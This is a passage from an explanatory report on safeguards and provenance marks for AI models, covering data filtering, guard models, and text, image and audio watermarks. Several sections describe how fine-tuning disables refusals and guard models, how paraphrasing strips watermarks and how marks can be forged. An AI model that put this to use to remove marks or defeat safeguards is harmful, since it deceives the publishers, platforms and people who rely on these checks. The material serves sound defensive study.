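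The two results are compatible. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything they could identify on the topic, while OpenAI left about half of several datasets in place. If the same fact appears in hundreds of documents, a model can still learn it after half of them are gone. A larger model may also need fewer examples to learn a fact, so developers might have to filter more thoroughly as models grow. Casper and colleagues note that filtering efforts are hard to compare because developers rarely publish how much they removed.

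Even a thoroughly filtered model can use hazardous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues asked their models 1,000 questions, each accompanied by a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences held up when the researchers both retrained a model and supplied them.

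This weakness may matter less than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who already has the right paper can read it without a model's help. However, a novice may not understand the paper or know which one to look for. Casper and colleagues expect a model without knowledge of a field to also be worse at finding information about it, but nobody had tested this directly in large models when they wrote.

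Filtering training data is also unsuitable for preventing many everyday harms. Writing a fraudulent email takes only ordinary writing skills, and a model without them would be useless. The school in the earlier example wants a model that can discuss violence in history but describes it carefully. A guard model can tell careful descriptions from careless ones, whereas removing documents about war would leave the model unable to teach the subject. Developers therefore have reason to filter out material on a few specialised dangers and supply a guard model for the rest.

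### Safeguards lost by accident

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. *DataShield* (2026) reports that standard toxicity filters, including Llama Guard, fail to identify the examples responsible because nothing in them looks harmful. A hospital that checks every document it uses for fine-tuning could still end up with a less safe model.

Filtering the pretraining data held up better under ordinary fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text, the filtered models got no better at the targeted biology, while circuit breaking quickly lost its effect. A safeguard that survives ordinary adaptation is valuable even if a determined attacker could eventually defeat it, because far more people adapt models for ordinary purposes than attack them.

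Guard models can fail in the same way. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 harmless examples of instructions and answers. An older version of Granite Guardian rejected 85% of harmful prompts before the training and none afterwards. Its replies no longer contained a recognisable verdict. The rejection rate of WildGuard, another open guard, fell from 35% to 5%.

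The test used only 20 harmful prompts and relied on keyword matching to judge the replies, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The training examples were also general instructions, whereas a careful deployer would probably adapt a guard using labelled messages. Hossain and colleagues developed a training method that preserved more of the guard's original behaviour. Granite Guardian trained this way still rejected 75% of the harmful prompts.

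A broken guard may be hard to notice. If the surrounding program blocks a message only when the guard's output contains the word "unsafe", it will let everything through once the guard stops producing clear labels, but the filter will still appear to be on. The school's staff could catch the fault by testing the guard after every change with a few messages it should block, and by having the program block any message that doesn't get a clear verdict.

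## How provenance marks are put into outputs and into weights

A provenance mark travels with the output, so a newspaper or a teacher could find it without access to the machine that ran the model, whereas a safety module works only on the computer that runs it. A developer can attach a provenance mark to a file, hide it in the words or pixels during generation, or build it into the weights.

### Signed metadata

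The main open standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude attaches C2PA credentials to supported image files, and camera makers use the same standard.

An image generator that follows C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, first writes statements about the image, called assertions, such as when it made the image and with which tool. A field named digitalSourceType records that AI made it. The program then computes a hash, a short code that changes if the image does, and adds it to the assertions. Finally, it signs the bundle with a private key. Only someone who holds that key can produce the signature, but anyone can verify it with the matching public key. The program usually stores the signed bundle, called a manifest, inside the image file.

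A newspaper that receives the picture can open it in software that supports the standard. The software recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest, which shows whether anyone has altered the picture since it was signed. It then verifies the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. If all the checks pass, the newspaper sees a badge or icon with the picture's history.

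A valid credential shows who signed the assertions and that nobody has changed them or the picture since, but not that the assertions are true. If a trusted signer labelled the flooded street as a photograph, the picture would pass every check. The history can also omit edits, for example if someone crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, then opens it in one that does and signs it again. C2PA treats the new signer as implicitly vouching for the crop.

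Anyone can also strip the metadata from a file. As a backup, the standard allows a "soft binding", which is either a watermark in the picture or a fingerprint computed from it. Software can use either one to look up a copy of the manifest in an online repository.

Plain text is harder to mark than a PDF or web page because it is only a sequence of characters, with no separate place for a manifest. C2PA's implementation guidance gives text as an example of a format that does not support embedding, and suggests keeping the manifest in a separate repository. More recent versions of the standard include a workaround that encodes the manifest as a run of invisible characters. It uses "variation selectors" from the Unicode character standard, which normally choose between visual forms of a character. There are 256 of them, so each can represent one byte of the manifest.

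These invisible characters can survive copying and pasting, but they are a poor solution. Constable and Hadley (2026) write in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for Unicode's technical committee, that the scheme breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. They also suggest that people who work on Unicode would expect such metadata to go in structured formats such as PDF. The C2PA specification recommends the method only where nothing else is feasible, according to docs.rs' *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for a program that implements it. The program can also remove the invisible characters without changing the visible text. A mark that is harder to separate from plain text has to be in the choice of words.

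### The red-green watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, hide a pattern in the choice of tokens. Before the software picks a token, it combines the previous token with a secret key to get a number, which it uses to split the vocabulary, apparently at random, into a green list and a red list. The same key and previous token always produce the same split, so a detector can recreate it. The software then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token, converts the scores to probabilities and draws the next token as usual.

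The effect depends on how many words could plausibly come next. If δ is 2, the odds of getting a green token rise by a factor of about 7.4. When many words would fit, green tokens that start with 25% of the probability end up with about 71%. But after "Barack", a model might give "Obama" a probability of 99%. Even if "Obama" is on the red list, its probability typically falls only to about 97%. A simpler version of the scheme, which bans red tokens altogether, would force the model to write something else.

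To check a text, the detector recreates the split at each position and counts the green tokens. It needs the key but not the model. It then calculates a score:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens in the text, T is the total number of tokens checked, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. In unmarked text, the share of green tokens should be about γ, so their expected number is γT. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance, so z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds γT.

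With γ = 0.25, a 200-token letter without the watermark would contain 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A count of 80 gives a z of about 4.9, which is strong evidence of the watermark. A detector set for 1% false alarms requires a z of at least 2.33, or 65 green tokens in this letter, so it would not flag a count of 60, which gives a z of only about 1.6.

Longer texts are easier to judge. In the letter with 60 green tokens, 30% of the tokens were green. The same share in a text of 800 tokens would give a z of about 3.3 and trigger the detector.

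The threshold should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A teacher who checked 1,000 honest essays at the 1% setting would wrongly flag about ten students. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which a human writer would exceed by chance about 3 times in 100,000. The 200-token letter would then need 75 green tokens to be flagged.

Even with this strict threshold, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of 200-token passages from a model with 1.3 billion weights, using γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. In most of the passages they missed, the model had little choice of words, often because it was repeating memorised text. Code poses a similar problem, since changing a token can break the program.

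The stated false-alarm rates are also approximate. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name fifty times gets fifty green tokens from one coincidence. The detector can avoid this by counting each pair of tokens only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-score still tends to produce more false alarms than the formula predicts and describes a variant of the scheme that allows an exact test.

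### Watermarks that preserve the average output

Favouring green tokens changes what a model writes. Suppose the model is describing the weather and gives "overcast" a probability of 90% and "grey" 10%. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the red-green scheme lowers the probability of "overcast" to about 85% on average over all possible keys, because the boost raises the probability of an unlikely word more than that of a word the model would probably have picked anyway.

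Another family of watermarks keeps the average at 90%. These schemes leave the model's probabilities unchanged and use the key instead of the usual random draw to choose each token. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a version by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate token a score r between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the highest r<sup>1/p</sup>, where p is the model's probability for that token.

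If "overcast" scores 0.5 and "grey" scores 0.9, their values are about 0.46 and 0.35, so the software picks "overcast". If "grey" scores 0.95 instead, its value rises to 0.60 and the software picks "grey". Over all possible keys, the software picks "overcast" exactly 90% of the time. The detector uses the key to recalculate the scores and checks whether they are unusually high for the tokens in the text.

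SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, belongs to the same family. It draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament, in which the key and the preceding tokens determine the winners. This preserves the model's probabilities only on average over many keys. With one fixed key, the same few preceding tokens always favour the same words, which could become noticeable if a phrase came up repeatedly. SynthID-Text therefore marks the token after a given sequence only the first time that sequence occurs (Desyatirikov, 2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test*).

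Anthropic uses a version of the SynthID-Text watermark for Claude models launched since 2 August 2026, to comply with European law. Desyatirikov found that by 8 November the company also listed two older models as marked. Anthropic says that Google tested the method on part of the traffic to its Gemini models and found no statistically significant difference in users' ratings. The watermark only works where the model can choose between several suitable words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so that word can't carry a mark. If Claude only corrects the grammar in someone's letter, the few words it changes may not be enough for detection.

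### Why marking during generation does not bind open models

Red-green and SynthID-Text both depend on the program that picks the tokens, which the provider controls for a closed model. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that Claude's watermark also applies when customers use supported models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

The user of an open-weight model controls the program that runs it. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that the user can draw tokens directly from the model's probabilities, which gives unmarked text. This can happen unintentionally, since a person who installs a different program to run the model, perhaps because it is faster, may never know that the developer's version added a watermark.

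Signed metadata has the same weakness, and signing keys add another problem. If a developer included a trusted private key with its released software, anyone who extracted the key could sign anything in the developer's name. If users signed with their own keys, the signature would show only that an unknown person had signed the file.

A host can still mark the output of an open model that it runs on its own servers. But when users run the model locally, the mark has to be in the weights, so that ordinary software produces marked output without a special step.

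### Training a model to imitate a marked one

The most widely used way to put a text watermark into a model's weights is distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model. The teacher has a watermarking program attached, and the student usually starts as a copy of the same model without the program. The student learns to favour the words that the teacher's watermark favours.

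Gu and colleagues tested two versions with the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model. In the first, the student trains on ordinary text, adjusting its weights to bring its next-token probabilities at every position closer to the teacher's watermarked ones. This requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. In the second, the teacher generates 640,000 watermarked passages and the student fine-tunes on them. The second version takes more computing because the teacher has to generate all the text first, but the student can be a different kind of model. In both versions, the detector for the original watermark also works on the student's text.

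The students learned strong watermarks well. At least half of their 200-token passages had detection scores that unmarked text would reach less than once in 10,000 times. Watermarks that change the text less were harder to learn. One likely reason is the number of patterns a student has to learn. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a red-green scheme based on the previous token has 50,000 splits. A scheme based on the previous two tokens has 2.5 billion, and the student will see most of those pairs rarely or never.

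Distillation also lets an outsider forge a mark by collecting marked text from someone else's model and training a student model on it to produce the same mark. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this on a chat model and advise against using a watermark to blame a particular model for a text.

Alternatively, the developer can use reinforcement learning to train the model and its detector together. Gloaguen and colleagues consider it an open question whether this method can support statistical guarantees like those of the red-green scheme.

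### Training against merging

Ordinary distillation teaches the student to produce the mark with exactly the weights it has at the end of training. Users often merge models, however, and merging moves the weights away from those values. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, therefore simulate a merge at every step of training. They begin with two copies of a model. One keeps its original weights, θ₀, while training changes the weights of the other, θ. Each step works as follows:

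1. The original model reads a passage of ordinary text and calculates its probabilities for the next token at each position. The program applies the red-green boost to the 100 most likely tokens, which gives the target probabilities.
2. The program picks a random number α between 0.1 and 1.
3. It creates a temporary merged model with the weights θ<sub>M</sub> = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀.
4. It measures how far the merged model's probabilities are from the target.
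5. It adjusts θ slightly to reduce that difference, leaves θ₀ unchanged and discards the merged model.

When α is 1, the merged model is the model in training, and the step is the same as in ordinary distillation. A smaller α dilutes the changes that carry the mark. If training has moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.54, a merge with α = 0.25 puts it at 0.51, a quarter of the way. Over 5,000 steps, training has to produce changes that create the watermark both at full strength and when diluted.

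On Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights, Scharff and colleagues needed about six hours on eight graphics cards, three times the total computing of ordinary distillation, which took four hours on four cards. Before any merging, the detection rate for English text at 1% false alarms was 98.0%, about the same as the 98.7% for ordinary distillation. Training covered only simple averaging with the original model, but the mark also survived other kinds of merge better than the mark from ordinary distillation did.

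### Editing the weights directly

A developer can also add a watermark without training the language model further. *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) adds a small random number to every weight in one part of a model, and these numbers are the watermark's key. The changes are too small to affect the quality of the text much, and the model runs as fast as before.

To check a text, the detector runs it through the original model and calculates how small changes to the same weights would make the text more probable. The result, called a gradient, is a direction of change. If the marked model wrote the text, the gradient tends to point the same way as the random numbers the developer added. The score is

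ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖)

where ξ is the key, g is the gradient, ‖g‖ is the gradient's length and σ is the standard deviation of the random numbers. The product ξ · g is large when the key and the gradient point in similar directions. For any text written without knowledge of the key, by a person or by another model, ψ follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The 2.33 threshold therefore gives 1% false alarms here too.

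*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) builds a form of the red-green scheme into the model's last layer, which turns its internal representation of the text so far into a score for each token. The edit groups these representations by meaning, gives each group its own green list and raises the scores of the tokens on that list. Since the list depends on the meaning of the preceding text, not its exact words, a paraphrase should often get the same list as the original.

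The OpenStamp detector compares how probable a text is under the marked model and under the original. Bakshi and colleagues tested it on two models with about seven billion weights each and report detection rates of at least 99% with a false alarm rate of 1%. In their tests, GaussMark's detection rate fell to about 40% for one combination of model and text, though GaussMark is a rival to their own method. Scharff and colleagues measured about 89% for GaussMark on a different model.

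OpenStamp's typical score for unmarked text, unlike GaussMark's, varies with the source, so no single threshold guarantees a 1% false alarm rate for every kind of writing. The developer must also keep the original last layer secret, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and recover the mark. OpenStamp therefore can't protect a model whose original weights are already public. GaussMark has the same limitation, because subtracting the original weights from the released ones would reveal its key.

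### What the "unremovable" proof assumes

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) adds a watermark to a model's weights and proves that it is "unremovable" under certain assumptions. In the last layer, each token can have a bias, a constant that the model adds to the token's score whatever the preceding text. The method adds a random number to each bias, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of ε. Tokens with positive numbers then appear more often, and tokens with negative numbers less often. The detector adds up the numbers for all the distinct tokens in a text, and a high total indicates the watermark.

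The proof treats the original biases and the released ones as two points in a space with one dimension for each token. To remove the mark, an attacker has to move from the released point towards the original. Christ and colleagues assume that, given everything the attacker knows, the original biases follow a bell curve centred on the released ones, so the original is equally likely to lie in any direction.

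In a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, a step in a random direction makes almost no progress towards any particular point. The attacker therefore has to move much farther than the developer did when adding the mark. The ratio of the two distances grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of tokens, which is about 224 for a vocabulary of 50,000. The theorem measures lost quality by distance from the original biases, so a model moved this far counts as poor.

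This first result concerns a detector that can examine the weights. Detecting the mark from text alone requires more assumptions:

- The attacker changes only the biases in the last layer.
- The text contains enough distinct tokens.
- For a fixed share of those tokens, the model had several roughly equally likely choices, and its probabilities remain close to those of the original model.
- The attacker's changes have little effect on the total used to convert scores into probabilities, and the random numbers for the distinct tokens are statistically independent.

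If these assumptions hold, the chance of missing the watermark becomes negligible as the number of distinct tokens grows. Christ and colleagues prove that the chance of a false alarm also becomes negligible. An attacker with limited knowledge is guaranteed to end up with a model that either still produces marked text or is of poor quality.

The assumption about the attacker's knowledge is the most important one. Anyone with the original weights could use them instead, and Christ and colleagues accept that no watermark can stop someone who can train a good model independently. Ordinary fine-tuning may also break the assumption, because training on human writing shows the model good unmarked text, which gives some information about the direction of the original weights. The proof also doesn't cover changes to weights other than the biases. Christ and colleagues argue that an attacker who succeeded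 that way could use the new model to find equivalent changes to the biases, but they leave a formal proof to later work.

Gloaguen and colleagues note that no prominent open model has biases in its last layer. A developer would have to add them as an extra component, which a user could disable.

The guarantee is also weak for short texts. For ε = 0.3, Christ and colleagues calculate that the chance of missing the mark is at most exp(−0.3<sup>4</sup> × T), where T is now the number of distinct tokens. For 100 distinct tokens, this limit is about 44%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 570 distinct tokens, but most of the responses in their experiments had fewer than 100. A larger ε gives a stronger mark, but at high values the model starts to repeat itself.

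### Marks in image generators

Many image generators first create a compressed version of a picture, which a component called a decoder then turns into pixels. *The Stable Signature* (2023) puts a watermark into the decoder. The developer chooses a fixed message, a string of ones and zeros, and fine-tunes the decoder to hide it in every picture. The training aims to let a separate program, the extractor, read the message while keeping the picture looking almost the same as one from the original decoder. Fine-tuning takes fewer than 500 images and about a minute on one graphics card.

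The detector compares the message it extracts with the one the developer chose. If the message has 48 digits, an unmarked picture should match about 24 of them by chance. The formula for z applies here too, with γ = 0.5 and T = 48. To keep false alarms to 1%, the detector would need at least 33 matches.

*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, calls Stable Signature the most representative method of its kind and describes others that fine-tune the part of the generator that creates the compressed picture. A newer method, DistSeal, uses the watermarking program as a teacher, training the decoder to reproduce pictures that already contain the mark, whereas Stable Signature uses only the extractor to guide training. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026), by DistSeal's developers, reports that DistSeal preserved the teacher's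 watermark pattern much better than Stable Signature did.

### Who can run the detector

A mark is only useful to people who can check for it. A newspaper with the key to a distilled red-green watermark could check a letter on an ordinary laptop, because that detector only counts tokens. Detecting GaussMark or OpenStamp requires running the model itself, which for the largest open models takes a data centre. Both detectors also use the original weights, which the developer must keep secret. Bakshi and colleagues therefore suggest that developers offer OpenStamp detection as an online service. The newspaper would then have to send the letter to the developer and rely on the service staying available.

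Publishing the key would remove this dependence, but it would also help people forge the mark or edit a text until the detector no longer flagged it.

Each key also works for only one developer's mark, so a newspaper that didn't know which model might have written a letter would have to try many detectors. With 20 independent detectors, each set for 1% false alarms, the chance that at least one would wrongly flag a human-written letter is about 18%. If each detector used Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold of 4, that chance would fall to about 0.06%, but the newspaper would miss more of the marked letters.

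## Whether provenance marks survive and what a missing mark means

A watermark in a model's weights is useful only if it is still there when people run the model, and many people run modified versions. In the main experiments on durability, researchers quantise, merge or fine-tune a marked model as an ordinary user would, without trying to remove the mark, then check whether a detector still recognises the model's text.

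### Ordinary changes to a model

Gloaguen and colleagues published the first systematic test in February 2025. They put several watermarks into the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and modified the marked models in common ways. Each model then continued the openings of 100 news articles for 200 tokens. The table shows how many of these texts the detectors recognised at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is looser than the 1% used in most later tests. The last column shows results for Christ and colleagues' mark, which adds a random number to each token's score.

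| Change to the marked model | Distilled red-green mark | GaussMark | Christ and colleagues' mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Quantised to four bits | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Half the weights set to zero (pruning) | 98–100% | 91–97% | Not tested |
| Merged half and half with the original model | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Fine-tuned on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
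| Fine-tuned on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |

With only 100 texts per test, the figures near 50% could easily be ten points too high or too low, but the overall pattern is clear. Quantisation and pruning made little difference, because both are meant to shrink a model without changing its behaviour. Someone who runs a four-bit copy on a laptop would therefore probably still produce marked text. Casper and colleagues cite this experiment when they list quantisation and pruning among the changes that can make marks undetectable, but its results suggest that merging and fine-tuning are the main problems.

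Christ and colleagues' mark survived merging best, though it needs an extra component that a user can disable. Fine-tuning with LoRA did less damage than fine-tuning all the weights. After 500 steps on web text, LoRA left 76% of the red-green texts detectable, compared with 35% for full fine-tuning.

In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) investigated why fine-tuning erases a red-green mark. The mark faded when they fine-tuned a model on ordinary text but survived when they used marked text. Ordinary writing contains more red tokens than the marked model's own output, so training on it gradually teaches the model to stop favouring green ones.

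Fine-tuning a marked model weakens the mark most on the subject of the fine-tuning. In July 2026, Scharff and colleagues distilled a red-green mark into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then fine-tuned one copy on maths and another on German. At a 1% false-alarm rate, detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the fine-tuning and to 28–40% on other subjects. A company that fine-tuned a marked model to answer German customers could lose most of the mark in its replies without knowing the mark existed.

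Scharff and colleagues' training method, which simulates merging, hardly helps against fine-tuning alone. After fine-tuning on German, the detector recognised 17% of German texts with their method and 14% with ordinary distillation. The method helps when someone merges the fine-tuned models. Hugging Face has more than 40,000 merged models. The next table gives detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate after a half-and-half merge of the German and maths models with the SLERP algorithm.

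| Language or subject of the text | Ordinary distillation | Merge-resistant training |
|---|---|---|
| English | 35% | 47% |
| German | 22% | 70% |
| Maths | 8% | 53% |

Scharff and colleagues report an average gain of 25 percentage points with SLERP and a maximum of 51. With their method, the merged model's German text was also easier to detect than either parent's, which scored 17% and 40%. Both parents carry the same mark, but fine-tuning has changed them differently. Averaging probably dilutes those changes more than it dilutes the mark.

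Merging a marked model with the original, unmarked one usually damages the mark more. For a distilled version of Aaronson's watermark, a half-and-half merge cut detection from about 88% to 7%. With merge-resistant training, detection after the merge was about 88%, though the method trains for almost exactly this situation. Detection of GaussMark, which Scharff and colleagues did not adapt, fell from 89% to 34%.

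Xue and colleagues instead train the mark to withstand the changes in the weights that are most likely to erase it. They also train the detector alongside the model so that it is matched to the pattern the model has learned. On a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, their detector recognised 92% of unaltered texts with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This fell to 28% after a half-and-half merge with the original model, and to 17% after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on maths. The last two rates were roughly double those of the best older mark in the same test, which scored 14% and 8%.

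A mark may last longer if a model learns it from more text. Gloaguen and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2, a small, older model, from scratch to imitate a marked teacher model on about nine billion tokens. They gave another copy the usual short distillation on about 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on maths, the detector flagged 91% of general texts from the copy trained from scratch and 48% from the other, at a 1% false-alarm rate. After the same amount of fine-tuning on web text, the gap was much smaller, at 57% and 47%. Training a modern model this way would be expensive, and results from such a small model may not apply to it.

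### Images and speech

Xue and colleagues also tested a marked image generator and detected 90% of its pictures at a 1% false-alarm rate when the generator was unmodified. Marks in image decoders also have weaknesses. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* lists a paper, "Stable Signature is Unstable", on removing the best-known of these marks.

Many marks in open speech generators depend on a separate marking step. Chatterbox, an open speech model from Resemble AI, marks every recording by default. For an experiment in *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) needed unmarked speech from Chatterbox and five other open systems, so they switched off the built-in marks.

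Even when the marking step runs, ordinary processing can destroy an audio mark. *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (2026) compares several marks after common kinds of compression and distortion. AudioSeal, a mark from Meta, scored perfectly after MP3 compression but failed after compression with Opus, a format widely used for internet calls. WavMark, from Microsoft, survived Opus but did badly with added background noise. A bank that checked a recorded phone call for a mark could therefore find it or miss it depending on how the call reached the bank.

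The same paper presents a mark built into the speech generator. This mark scored at least 0.96 out of 1 in all of these tests, but its developers ran the comparison, so independent tests may be less favourable. Marks can also fail under processing that their developers did not anticipate. According to *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026), recent marks survive traditional audio processing but remain vulnerable to newer AI-based tools, including some that compress speech or remove noise. The kind of AI-based compression that developers use in training strongly affects how well a mark withstands other kinds.

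### Deliberate removal

Someone who wants to remove a mark can change either the model or its output. Ordinary fine-tuning already weakens marks in the weights, so fine-tuning intended to remove them should be even more effective. Changing the output requires no access to the weights. When Xue and colleagues had a small open model rewrite their marked texts, the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was 32% after one rewrite and 17% after three.

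*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) argues that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can withstand a determined attacker, whatever pattern it uses. A watermarked essay is one of an enormous number that would answer the same question equally well. If an attacker can keep making small random changes while rejecting any that lower the quality, the essay eventually becomes effectively a random choice from all the good answers. A detector with few false alarms flags very few of those answers, so it will probably not flag this one.

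The argument shows only that the essay's quality is preserved, not its meaning, so the final version could make quite different points. The result is also interesting only if the attacker's own tools are much weaker than the marked model, because otherwise the attacker could use them to write a new essay.

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) also questioned the assumptions that a text loses all trace of its starting point within a practical number of changes and that the attacker can reliably judge quality. They generated 270 marked texts with three watermarks and altered them with seven kinds of edit, making up to 1,000 changes to a text.

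To test whether altered texts keep traces of their originals, researchers asked AI models which of two originals an altered text came from. The models answered correctly in all 4,555 tests, although stronger models had to settle the 53 cases that the first model failed. The researchers also compared automatic judges of quality with people's ratings of 795 altered texts. The best judge had an F1 score of 77%, so many errors could build up over hundreds of changes.

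The attacks removed the mark in 26% of cases on average. When people checked whether the text had kept its quality, the success rate dropped to about 10%, so the conditions for guaranteed removal did not hold in practice. But the successful attacks show that a text can lose its watermark long before it loses every trace of its origin.

Xue and colleagues' rewriting results look much worse for watermarks than these. Text length may explain part of the difference, because Xue and colleagues tested 200-token passages, while one of Harel-Canada and colleagues' prompts asked for a 500-word article. Xue and colleagues also tested marks in the model's weights, and they report no human check on whether the rewritten texts were still good. Whether a mark can be removed, and how easily, therefore depends on the mark, the length of the text and how much quality the attacker is willing to lose.

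*CLUE-MARK* (2024) proves a separate limit for images. No watermark can have all four of these properties:

- The detector does not flag pictures without the mark.
- The detector finds the mark in every marked picture.
- Nobody without the key can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones.
- The mark survives every change that preserves a picture's quality.

Roughly, the last property is too demanding. If marked and unmarked pictures are equally good, replacing a marked picture with an unmarked one counts as a change that preserves quality, so the detector would have to flag the unmarked picture too. This rules out a perfect mark, but not one that survives cropping, compression and other common edits.

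Someone using open models may not need to remove a watermark, because they can choose a model that never had one. Even a perfectly durable watermark would identify only the output of models that carry it.

### Forged marks

Marks can also be forged, so that they appear on something the marked model did not make. Distillation makes this possible for text. Audio marks have a similar weakness, and Müller and Debus cite a study in which attackers replaced genuine marks with forged ones in nearly every attempt.

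Gloaguen and colleagues consider forgery less important for open-weight models than for closed ones. A forged mark could damage a closed provider's reputation by making harmful text appear to come from its service. With an open model, anyone can produce harmful text that carries a genuine mark, so even a genuine mark is weak evidence that the developer is responsible.

A false mark can still hurt the person whose work carries it. *ShapeMark* (2026), which presents a watermark for hosted image generators, warns that people could forge marks to make harmless content look like a particular model's output. A politician caught on tape could have a mark added to the recording and then claim it was AI-generated.

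Müller and Debus found that marks can also mislead detectors that are not designed to look for them. Many deepfake detectors learn to recognise artificial speech from examples of real and fake recordings. If only the fake examples carry a watermark, the detector may learn to recognise the watermark instead of the artificial speech. To test this, they trained two detectors on the same recordings but watermarked the fakes for only one of them.

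The detector trained on marked fakes missed 80% of fakes that had no mark, compared with 37% for the other detector. It also wrongly flagged 58% of genuine recordings to which the mark had been added, while the other flagged 0.3%. Training on real and fake recordings that were equally likely to carry the mark solved both problems.

A commercial detector showed a milder form of the same fault. It wrongly flagged 4% of 100 genuine English recordings as fake, and 13% once they carried Chatterbox's mark. The vendor confirmed that the detector's training data contained a lot of marked speech. Unlike the experimental detector, it still caught nearly all unmarked fakes, so the fault mainly harmed real speakers.

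### Who marks content in practice

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two pictures with each, usually one of a PhD student and one deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then checked the files with public detection tools and read each provider's documentation and any available code.

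Only 19 of the 50 systems (38%) had a machine-readable mark, and some of those marked only some of their pictures. Marking was most common among companies that ran their own models:

| Type of system | Systems tested | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Company running its own model | 10 | 8 |
| App using another company's model through an online connection | 15 | 6 |
| Open model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
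| App using a model under its own brand, without naming the source | 15 | 3 |

Five of the ten Hugging Face systems were among the most-downloaded open image models. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran these five through the site's built-in test page, and none produced a detectable mark. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which developed the base models, provide invisible watermarking with some of their models. Six other systems in the study had this watermark without any disclosure, but many that used the same developers' models did not have it. A watermark included in the developer's software can evidently be lost when someone else builds an app with the model.

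Documentation doesn't reliably show whether an open model uses provenance marks. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of 16 prominent families of open text, image and video models and found no mention of provenance methods. They caution that a developer may use a method without reporting it, as happened with the undisclosed watermarks in the image study.

Visible labels were even rarer than machine-readable marks. Nine of the 50 image generators added one, and five of those let users remove it, for example by paying for a subscription. Companies have a reason to leave marks out because customers often want pictures with no sign of AI, but marks also help developers keep AI-generated pictures out of their training data.

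Rijsbosch and colleagues did this work before the EU's marking duty took effect in August 2026, so more systems may now mark their output. They also could not detect a private watermark unless the provider mentioned it or released a detector.

A mark in the original file may not reach the people who see the picture. Rijsbosch and colleagues write that social media platforms often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. Their test used files saved directly from each generator, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Of the 19 systems with marks, 11 relied on metadata and had no invisible watermark. If a platform stripped the metadata, pictures from only eight of the 50 systems could still carry a mark, and five of those eight marked only some of their pictures. For four of the other systems, a platform could use a fingerprint of the picture to look up the lost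 record, if it chose to check.

Even when a mark survives, the platform has to check for it and show a label, because a reader scrolling through a news feed will not run a detector.

### What a flag or a missing mark shows

Suppose a publisher runs a watermark detector on 100,000 texts. People wrote 70,000 of them, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of those. Another 20,000 came from AI models with intact marks, and the detector finds 95% of them. The last 10,000 came from open models that people had fine-tuned or merged, and the detector finds only 20% of them.

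| Source | Texts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70,000 | 700 | 69,300 |
| AI models with intact marks | 20,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| Altered open models | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 21,700 | 78,300 |

About 97% of the flagged texts are AI-generated, so a flag is strong evidence. But about 11% of the 78,300 unflagged texts are also AI-generated, mostly by altered open models, so the publisher would have been wrong to treat them all as human writing.

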